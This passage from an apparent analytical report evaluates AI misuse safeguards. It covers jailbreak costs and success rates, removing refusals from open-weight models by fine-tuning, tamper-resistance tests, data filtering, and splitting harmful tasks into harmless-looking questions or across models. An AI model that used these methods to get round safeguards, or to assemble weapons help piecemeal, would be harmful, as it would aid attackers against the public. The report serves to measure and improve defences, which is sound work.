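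Seven hours is short compared with the months a biological weapons project might take, but that is how long a specialist took, and the institute expects a novice to need far longer. An attacker outside the laboratory may also lose accounts, which a timed test may not reflect.

Protection also varies within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the institute (Davies, 2025), contrasts jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have concentrated their strongest filters on biology, and those filters may have no effect on requests about other subjects. The institute also found that coverage could be uneven within a category, and that some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

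Data from a public attack competition gave little support to the idea that more intelligent models are harder to fool. A standard measure of scientific reasoning accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into building and testing defences. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the filter monitoring it has not improved to match.

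In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automation makes expert hours a less stable measure, because computing time can replace work that once needed a specialist. The Decoder reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

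In tests published in July 2026, FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models with an automated toolkit and estimated what an attacker using the toolkit would spend to find a universal jailbreak. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across every domain tested and $24 for cyber alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one by this method would cost more than $14,000.

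Righetti's novices, described in the first section, have at least $10,000, so any of them could afford to break the two weaker models at these prices. A price of $14,000 would exceed the budget of the poorest novices, but an expert group with $1 million could easily afford it. Besides the money, an attacker would first need something like FAR.AI's toolkit and the skill to run it.

The estimates could be wrong in either direction. FAR.AI assumes a low-effort attacker, and for some models adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. FAR.AI also held back some attacks. The $14,000 figure is therefore a lower limit for one search method, and a jailbreak might cost much less to find with a better one.

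Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on hazardous biology prompts had risen to 73.5% when Marshall and colleagues retested it in early July 2026. That is a large improvement in protection against people who ask directly, but FAR.AI's result later that month suggests that it did little to stop someone willing to spend a few hundred dollars. The comparison is rough because the two groups may not have tested exactly the same version of the service.

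### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the most thoroughly attacked safeguards. They are separate filters that screen users' messages and the model's replies. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced classifiers that guard a model against jailbreaks. Outside attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on a prototype, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version. On a set of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak attempts, this version cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points.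 It added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration system to the public for a week and offered prizes for defeating it. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight stages, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the participants spent about 3,700 hours in total.

An average of 4.4% is close to the 5% in the worked example, but it is very weak evidence about how the public contest would turn out. The automated attacks were a fixed set, and most failed. In the public contest, people learned from each failure, and one success was enough to produce a method that others could have reused. The contest also shows why the time one expert takes to find a jailbreak can mislead. When hundreds of people search at once, the risk depends on how soon the first of them succeeds and whether that person shares the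 result.

Anthropic described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in 2026. It refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and roughly 1,700 hours of attacks found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic built and tested the system itself, so the result deserves less weight than an outside team's would. The result is at least consistent with FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5.

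### Cisco's multi-turn tests

In late July 2026, news reports said that researchers at Cisco, the networking and security company, had bypassed the bioweapons safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five conversational turns. Digital Trends credits the finding to a Wall Street Journal investigation. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* combines it with the claim that attacks on 15 models succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, so a reader could easily take these as success rates for bioweapons questions.

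The range comes from *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a broader study that Cisco had published on 27 May. Conley and Chang tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI on subjects that included hate speech, profanity, murder, bomb threats and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. They report no separate rate for biological weapons. Neither news article gives a success rate for the five-turn test, so the test shows that such a bypass is possible but not how often one works.

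The May study is still useful evidence about persistence. Conley and Chang sent each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all. They also made 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. For each attempt, they recorded whether the attacker achieved the objective. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Success with a single prompt | Success in multi-turn attacks |
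|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but when the attacker could adapt, GPT-5.4 gave in more than twice as often as Claude. Grok gave in to multi-turn attacks half as often with its reasoning mode on, so one setting can matter as much as the choice of model. A buyer who compared only single-prompt results would miss both differences.

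All three Amazon models did better against multi-turn attacks than against single prompts. More attempts at the same requests could only have raised an attacker's chance of eventual success, so the two tests must differ in more than the number of attempts. They used different formats, and the researchers chose many of the prompts because they were likely to work. The researchers also counted individual attacks, about 4.8 per conversation, so the multi-turn figure is not the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded.

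None of these figures gives a reliable value of g for weapons. Most categories had only about five attacks per model, and multi-turn success across all the models varied widely by subject, from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder. The researchers tested the models without the system prompts and content filters of a finished product, and companies have added the most filtering for biology. The models are also older than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which FAR.AI tested.

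Cisco has a commercial interest too. Its summary of the study concludes that security must move outside the model, and mentions a Cisco product that provides such security. That conclusion may well be right, and it fits the institute's account of why some models became harder to break. Chang told the Journal that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. Under the formula above, this is true of any model with an answer rate above zero, so it matters a great deal how persistent the user is.

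### Whether a jailbroken answer is any good

A model may comply with a request and still give a useless answer, but early jailbreak research often counted any response that wasn't a refusal as a success. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) graded responses on whether the model refused and how specific and convincing its answer was. It found that earlier methods had greatly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, and that jailbreaks which got past a model's safety training tended to make the model less capable.

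It is hard to measure directly how much accuracy a model loses on weapons questions when it is jailbroken, because nobody can safely check a weapons recipe by following it. In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this loss, which they called the jailbreak tax, on harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. They made models refuse these questions, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Across eight jailbreaks, accuracy fell by as much as 92%, though the loss varied widely from one attack to another.

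Even a small loss of accuracy from a jailbreak can matter in a long project. Suppose an unrestricted model gives a correct answer 95% of the time and a jailbroken one 90% of the time. If a project needs 20 correct answers and the user can't recognise a mistake, the chance that all 20 are right falls from 36% to 12%. A trained user loses less, because they can spot a bad answer and ask again. Some of the specialists quoted in Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* thought chatbots could be especially dangerous for people who already understand laboratory work. A jailbreak that makes the model's answers worse would hinder those people less than it would hinder novices.

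The UK AI Security Institute's results count against relying on the tax as a safeguard. Its universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This doesn't contradict the earlier studies, because Nikolić and colleagues measured how much a set of existing attacks degraded the answers, while the institute's experts kept working until they had a jailbreak that preserved answer quality. A determined attacker would do the same if they could judge that quality. But "close to" could still mean a gap of a few percentage points, which is enough for the example above to hold.

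The institute's report covers models released up to October 2025, so how much a jailbreak worsens the answers of 2026 models is less clear. Cisco's tests can't settle this because they record only success or failure. To find out, a tester would have to give the same technical questions to a jailbroken model and to a helpful-only version of it (one set up not to refuse), and have experts grade the answers without knowing which version gave them. Until someone publishes such a comparison for a current model, it would be unwise to assume that jailbreaking the model spoils its answers.

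### Effort and repair time

A low refusal rate is informative by itself. If a model answers half of all hazardous requests, nobody needs a jailbreak, and further testing won't show that its refusals protect anyone. A high refusal rate rules out this simplest failure, but it doesn't show how well the model would hold up against a determined person. That depends on how much effort it takes to get reliable access, meaning accurate answers to most of the questions a project would require.

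The value of such a figure depends on how thoroughly people searched for jailbreaks. "No universal jailbreak found" could describe an afternoon's work by one employee or thousands of hours by outside specialists with prize money at stake. A useful report would therefore give the number of people, their skills and tools, the hours they spent, and how accurate the resulting answers were. Effort is also the easiest evidence to use in a risk calculation, because the analyst can compare it with the time and money that different actors have.

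The other useful figure is how long a jailbreak keeps working. Suppose attackers take T days on average to find a new universal jailbreak after the developer closes the last one, and the developer takes d days to close it. The share of time during which one is open is then

**d / (T + d)**

If a new jailbreak appears an average of 60 days after the last one is repaired, and repairs take 3 days, a working jailbreak exists about 5% of the time. If repairs take 30 days, one exists about 33% of the time. The model's refusal rate on a standard benchmark of direct questions could be the same in both cases, because the benchmark contains no jailbreaks.

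Fixing jailbreaks quickly helps most against people who rely on ones that others have found. It helps less against the person who discovers one, who may need only a few dozen requests and could send them all on the first day. The developer also has to learn that the jailbreak exists. Ynet quotes the biologist Kevin Esvelt as saying, about dangerous information in general, that companies can't fix a problem unless an expert has warned them about it. Prizes for reporting jailbreaks can help developers learn of them sooner, but someone planning an attack has reason not to report one.

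Developers publish much less about repair times than about refusal rates, and the evidence is not encouraging. The weakness that the institute's experts exploited in 10 minutes was already public. Some of FAR.AI's successful attacks used components from public forums and code repositories, which it says a person could find in about 15 minutes. OpenAI made several updates after the institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from checking whether the final safeguards worked.

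## Open weights and the removal of refusals by fine-tuning

So far, this report has considered attackers who can only send messages to a model that the developer runs. With an open-weight model, they can also change the weights, the billions of numbers learned in training. They don't need a jailbreak, because they can retrain the model until it stops refusing or download a copy that someone else has already retrained.

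### Why refusals come off

A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Developers add refusals afterwards by fine-tuning, which means further training on a much smaller set of examples. This changes when the model answers but leaves most of its knowledge intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. A second round of fine-tuning can remove the refusals at a tiny fraction of the cost of pretraining.

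Developers who release a model's weights also lose their other safeguards. A user who runs the model can leave out any filter that came with it, and the developer has no accounts to monitor or ban. The developer also cannot recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded, so a method of removing safeguards that works on those copies will keep working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's models. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

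The published refusal rate of an open-weight model therefore describes only its default behavior. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, gives a rate of 88.9% for refusing or steering away from harmful requests, averaged over conversation turns and types of harm. This figure is useful to a company that plans to put Beam into a product unchanged, but it is very weak evidence about g, the chance of getting help, for someone willing to use an altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, so even a novice who doesn't know how to train a model may find an altered one that suits them.

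### The first demonstrations

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a closed model, and they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore lower the model's refusal rate without meaning to.

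Anjali Gopal and colleagues studied the same question in biology later that year. They asked hackathon participants to find out how to obtain and release a pandemic virus, using two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The ordinary version mostly refused. The version with its refusals removed gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain the virus. The study showed what information the refusals had blocked, but it could not show uplift because it had no group working with a search engine alone.

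### OpenAI's attack on its own model

The most thorough public test of this kind came from a developer, OpenAI. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused, although determined attackers would not use that version. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, the researchers took the role of an attacker. They assumed this attacker had machine-learning expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

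They first retrained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general science questions. The released version had the highest refusal rate of the open-weight models in BioTIER. BioTIER used different prompts, but the contrast still shows that a high refusal rate offers little protection once someone alters the weights.

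They then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology by training it on specialist data and in using a web browser. On a test of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat an approximate expert baseline of 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the four internal biology benchmarks and lower on the other three. In four further tests run with SecureBio, the two models were about level on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in making a known threat.

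The original model never refused on the cyber tests, so there were no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. Training it on 264 hacking puzzles raised its score on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. In simulated networks, where a model must chain many steps together, none of the models succeeded without hints. Judging risk by refusal rates on these tests would have ranked the two domains in the wrong order, because the model refused the threat-creation questions but turned out to be much more capable there than on the cyber tasks it complied with.

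OpenAI had an interest in the outcome, and the results contributed to its decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also say a better attacker might have got further, because their training data were limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try teaching the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. Their worst-case estimate is therefore a lower limit. Still, a seven-figure budget is far more than the novices in Righetti's table could spend, and few developers have run comparable tests. When Casper and colleagues first circulated their review in 2025, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release.

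### Making refusals harder to remove

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to train refusals that survive tampering, meaning any alteration of a model's weights or internal workings. Papers that introduce these defences often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have needed at most several hundred fine-tuning steps to defeat them. (A step is one update of the weights, usually based on a small batch of examples.)

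*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. For each combination of model and tampering method, the team searched for the settings that did the most damage, and counted a result only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. They graded the answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a specific and convincing reply.

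Every model had at least one weakness that raised its score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results. One defence lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any tampering the defended model got only about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the undefended one, a drop that few developers would accept.

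The results depended heavily on the strength of the attack. A carefully tuned defence reduced one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack, but no version of the two defences tuned this way kept the score below 0.82 under the full-strength attack. Differences in attack strength probably explain much of the gap between what inventors claim and what outsiders find, which is a good reason to ask who attacked a model when its developer calls it tamper-resistant.

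StrongREJECT doesn't check whether an answer is correct, so these scores show that people can remove refusals but are weaker evidence of what they would gain. The limit on lost ability helps with this, because without it some tampered models scored as very harmful but had become much less capable. One fell from 59% to 18% on the general knowledge test.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal something it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on data from which they had filtered out documents on dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

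The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that stands in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous itself. The filtered models did no better than chance in the version that did not show them the answer options, and the team saw no loss on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. They resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid those other defences but restored none of the biology in the filtered models.

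The barrier is modest in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, or roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train for longer, but argue that good training data would be harder to get than computing time, since the harmless dataset and test they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make. Real weapons data should be even harder to assemble, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need. The models were also small and much less capable than others of their size.

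A more awkward problem is that the filtered models could use the missing knowledge when given a passage containing it. An attacker could connect the model to a search tool to find such passages. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tool could read the passage without the model, so the model would add little. That is right for someone who only needs to look up a fact, but less convincing for a novice who finds the right paper and can't follow it. Another defence made the models worse at using such passages, but it failed when the team combined supplied text with fine-tuning.

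OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. It cut several biology datasets to about half their usual share in pretraining, but the model still did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut. The results may differ because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject entirely, whereas halving a dataset leaves a great deal to learn from. But the models also differ greatly in size and training, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

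Two later papers suggest that developers could do better, at least with medical knowledge as a stand-in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filtered individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models, and the largest learned roughly as much medicine as an unfiltered model would have learned with one seven-thousandth of the computation. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. Restoring that knowledge to a model with 1 billion parameters took more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as it did after filtering alone. Both papers used far smaller models than the ones people worry about, and medicine may be easier or harder to remove than the narrow knowledge that matters for weapons.

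Developers of specialised biology models already depend on filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the training data for the genome model Evo 2 left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later improved some of the model's dual-use capabilities by fine-tuning it on the missing data. It is unclear how much the filter still limited those capabilities after fine-tuning, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

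In the risk formula, filtering lowers u while refusals lower g, so a refusal test can miss the benefit of filtering completely.

### What is left for closed models to withhold

Open models also limit what the refusals of closed models can achieve. Suppose a novice with a search engine has a 1% chance of success at some harmful task. A freely available model with its refusals removed would raise this to 3%, and a better closed model would raise it to 4% if it never refused. The closed model's uplift over the search engine is 3 percentage points and the open model's is 2. If the closed model refuses perfectly, the novice uses the open one and still has a 3% chance. The refusals have withheld

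**3 − 2 = 1 percentage point**

The developer of the closed model could truthfully say that the model would give 3 points of uplift without refusals and that its refusals are perfect. But a reader who concluded that the refusals prevent 3 points of uplift would overestimate their effect by a factor of three. If an open model were just as good, even perfect refusals would prevent no uplift.

This assumes that everyone who fails with the closed model switches to the open one. Some people won't know that altered models exist, and the largest open models need expensive hardware or a company willing to host them. If half of the novices would use only the closed service, its refusals withhold 3 points from them and 1 point from the rest, or 2 points on average. Refusals on popular closed models can therefore still provide considerable protection against people who don't look far for alternatives.

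The available measurements give the gap between open and closed models in time, as the age of the closed models that the best open ones now match. Nobody publishes it in points of uplift. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January open models had trailed by an average of four months on its index of general capability, a difference about as large as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On cyber, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate from October. The table adds Epoch AI's general figure from October 2025.

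| Source and date | Subject | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

AISI found that the cyber gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so Epoch's later figure does not show that the gap has widened again.

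Open models that are only a short time behind closed ones can still be much worse at the hardest tasks. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, did better than the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 in tests by the British institute and its American counterpart, but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. Its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits, so users did not need to alter the model to get this help. Closed models' refusals matter most for the tasks that only those models can do.

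The lag also limits how long refusals can withhold uplift. Suppose the uplift available from the best closed models rises by half a point a month and open models follow four months behind. Refusals by closed models then withhold about 2 points at any moment (0.5 × 4), but what a given model withholds today will be freely available in four months. Defenders can use those months to repair software or improve the screening of DNA orders. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the narrowing gap leaves them less time.

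The general index is only a rough guide to capability in biology. In July 2025, OpenAI took the precaution of treating ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biology, the first model it had put at that level. With open models four months behind closed ones, the best open models of May 2026 would match closed models from around January 2026, half a year after that decision. If biology has followed the general trend, some open models have probably passed the level at which OpenAI began adding stronger precautions, and the reassuring result for gpt-oss is weak evidence about them.

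### The dispute over the baseline

The same comparison comes up when a developer decides whether to release an open model. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to a High level of capability, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High. On the second question, OpenAI found that another open model already matched or came close to gpt-oss-120b's scores on most evaluations.

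This is marginal risk, as defined in the first section, and the reasoning is sound for a single release. OpenAI's comparison may even have overstated what gpt-oss added, because the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the models they compared it with.

Critics reply that each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose five developers release open models one after another, each adding 0.4 percentage points of success over the best model before it. A rule that allows any release adding less than 0.5 points would allow all five. Together they add 2 points, the same as the open model's uplift in the example above, although nobody decided that 2 points was acceptable. Over the five releases, the uplift that perfect refusals on the closed model withhold falls from 3 points to 1.

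OpenAI's own researchers accept much of this. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open models to high or critical levels in small steps.

A developer can argue that holding back would have achieved little because a competitor would have released a similar model within months. This is often plausible, since the leading open models are close in capability. But if all five developers in the example act on that prediction, they make it come true. Waiting also has drawbacks, since open models allow independent research, including on safety, and help keep a few companies from controlling the technology. However, a developer that waits can still release the model later, whereas it can never withdraw a model it has released.

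Developers could answer the critics and still account for existing models by reporting uplift over both the best open model available and a fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI. The fifth release would then show an uplift of 0.4 points over the best open model and 2 points over the fixed baseline, so the accumulated rise would be visible before the developer published the weights.

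## Splitting a harmful task into questions that models answer

Someone who can't jailbreak a model or retrain an open one may still get help with a harmful project by splitting it into smaller requests that each look harmless and that the model is supposed to answer. This is called task decomposition. The model answers each request, and the person combines the answers.

A harmless example shows why a refusal test misses a task split into smaller questions. Suppose a chatbot is given the location of a prize in one of 64 boxes, and its only rule is never to reveal the box. Testers ask for the box in a thousand ways and the chatbot refuses every time, so its refusal rate is 100%. A player instead asks whether the prize is in the left half of the room, and the chatbot answers because that leaves 32 boxes. Each further question of this kind halves the number again, so six answers identify the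 box (2⁶ = 64), even though no answer reveals it on its own.

Adding the player's questions to the test wouldn't help. Each has innocent uses (a cleaner may need to know which half of the room to leave alone), so a model that refused them would score worse for over-refusal. Unlike the requests described earlier that hide a toxin's sequence in an attached file, a fully split project has no single request that contains the whole hazard for a sufficiently careful model to find.

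### Dividing the work between two models

Many harmful projects have a difficult part that is innocent and an easy part that is harmful. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested what happens when a capable model that refuses harmful requests does the difficult part and a weaker model that doesn't refuse them does the harmful part.

One of their tests used 100 programming problems, each with three possible security flaws, for 300 tasks in all. The aim was to produce working code that contained the chosen flaw, as someone might do to sabotage a shared software project. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's best model, nearly always refused. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model, usually complied but wrote poor code. When Opus wrote secure code and Llama then added the flaw, they succeeded 43% of the time. Neither model succeeded more than about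 3% of the time alone, even when it did both steps itself. In a second test, on 130 hacking scripts, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the weaker model alone.

Opus never produced anything harmful in these successful attempts, so better refusal training would not have prevented them. The results also mean that a single assessment of misuse risk before release isn't enough. Months after a strong model's release, another company could release a weak model that is useful for misuse in combination with it.

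The evidence is old and somewhat artificial, since Claude wrote the tasks, GPT-4 judged the results, and all of the models are now obsolete. The combined success rate also overstates what the strong model added, because some weak models could complete some of the tasks alone. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time by itself and 50% with Opus, so Opus added about 26 percentage points.

### Measuring leaked information

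If no single answer is harmful, a tester needs to measure something other than harmful answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring how much closer the answers bring someone to the forbidden knowledge. Their measure starts with a question whose correct answer the tester knows, and compares how confident the attacker is in that answer before and after talking to the model:

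**leakage = p(after) × log [ p(after) / p(before) ]**

In the prize example, p is 1/64 at the start. After three answers it is 1/8, and the leakage is 1/8 × log₂ 8, or 0.375. After six answers p is 1, and the leakage is 6. The refusal rate on direct questions is 100% throughout.

Multiplying by the final probability keeps the measure from exaggerating trivial gains. An attacker whose confidence rises from 0.1% to 0.9% gains ninefold, as does one who goes from 10% to 90%, but the first is still almost certainly wrong. The formula scores the second attacker 100 times as high. It also subtracts what the attacker already believed, so unlike a refusal rate, it measures marginal risk.

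Glukhov and colleagues tried this on questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They chose biology and chemistry questions that a safety filter flagged, and placed the same filter in front of the model under attack. A small model tried to extract the answers in about six exchanges, using subquestions or a standard jailbreak method. With Mistral 7B as the attacker, measured leakage in biology was 0.95 with subquestions and 0.43 with the jailbreak. In chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could be due to chance. In biology, the filter flagged an average of 0.34 messages per attack with subquestions and 1.15 with the jailbreak.

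Glukhov and colleagues also prove that limiting leakage has a price. Suppose a developer guarantees that no answer leaks more than a small amount ε. If the answers don't reinforce one another, k answers can leak up to k × ε. Keeping 100 answers below a total of 1 therefore requires an ε of 0.01. One way to achieve this is to withhold answers at random. If the most revealing question could leak 0.5, the model may answer only

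**0.01 / 0.5 = 2%**

of the time. A legitimate user who asks the same kind of question gets an answer just as rarely, and so loses 98% of the benefit. This is the treatment that the mathematics requires when the developer knows nothing about who is asking. A developer that can verify some users, or see what else they have asked, has better options.

The measure also requires a question with a known answer and an attacker whose confidence the tester can read. These conditions are easy to meet with a small model and a multiple-choice test, but hard to meet with a person planning months of work. Even if the person's confidence rises, that doesn't show that they could act on the answer.

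### Questions that models refuse

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) points out a more basic weakness in the early experiments. Two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions when asked directly, so an attacker had no reason to split them. Leading models also answered the example hacking tasks that Jones and colleagues had published. A fair test needs questions that weak models get wrong and that strong models are able to answer but refuse.

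Such questions are rare. The team generated 4,800 candidates and kept only 50 biology questions, along with some on cybersecurity. They then asked the biology questions directly, tried four kinds of jailbreak, and had a small open-weight model split each question into smaller ones, collect the answers and choose a final option. The table shows the share of questions that some of the tested models answered correctly.

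| Model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

GPT-5 resisted jailbreaks far better than the other models, but splitting the questions worked about as well on it as on the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training a model to resist jailbreaks apparently did little to stop it from answering the harmless-looking parts of a split question. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions anyway, splitting worked less well than a jailbreak.

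The table makes the gain look larger than it is. A refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses nearly everything scores worse than guessing. If each question has four options, as in WMDP, guessing gets 25% right, and splitting the questions for GPT-5 adds about 26 percentage points over guessing, not the 49 points that separate the first and last columns. The test is also small, and nobody checked the answers in a laboratory; the team treated an answer as correct if three capable models agreed on it.

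Refusals still had some effect, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the subquestions. When a model would answer a question directly, splitting the question made the final answer less accurate, because the small model could choose the wrong subquestions or combine the answers badly. An attacker therefore gains from splitting a question only when the model refuses to answer it directly.

The same problem arises when agents carry out tasks instead of answering questions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 253 harmful agent tasks, each split into three to nine subtasks. Three safety models that had not helped write the subtasks judged whether each one looked benign, without seeing the other subtasks or the overall aim. This check matters because a subtask that revealed the aim would only test whether agents refuse openly harmful requests.

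### Pooling the answers of several models

A simpler way around refusals is to ask another model the refused question. The attacker then gets no answer only if every model refuses. A group of models therefore refuses at most as many questions as its most permissive member, and fewer if the models refuse different questions.

Marshall and colleagues measured how many of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts someone could get answered by using several models, counting a prompt as refused if a model declined it at least seven times out of ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 (95.2%). Adding a second model raised the total to 384, and six models together answered 388. All 52 models refused the remaining ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate of 96.4% is therefore accurate for Claude but is very weak evidence about what someone using several chatbots could find out.

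DeepSeek-V3.1 was so permissive that pooling hardly mattered. The four closed models that the team retested in July 2026 give a better idea of how refusals overlap. Together they answered about 60% of the prompts, and Claude Opus 4.8 contributed none that the others had refused. If the models refused independently of one another, the chance that all four would refuse a prompt, using their July refusal rates in the order GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus, would be

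**0.523 × 0.680 × 0.735 × 0.950 ≈ 0.25**

and the group would answer about 75%. If the stricter models refused everything that GPT-5.5 refused, the group would answer only about 48%. The actual figure lies between the two, so these models tend to refuse the same prompts but leave some gaps that another model fills. (The comparison is rough, because the separate rates are averages over ten attempts and the pooled figure uses the seven-in-ten rule.)

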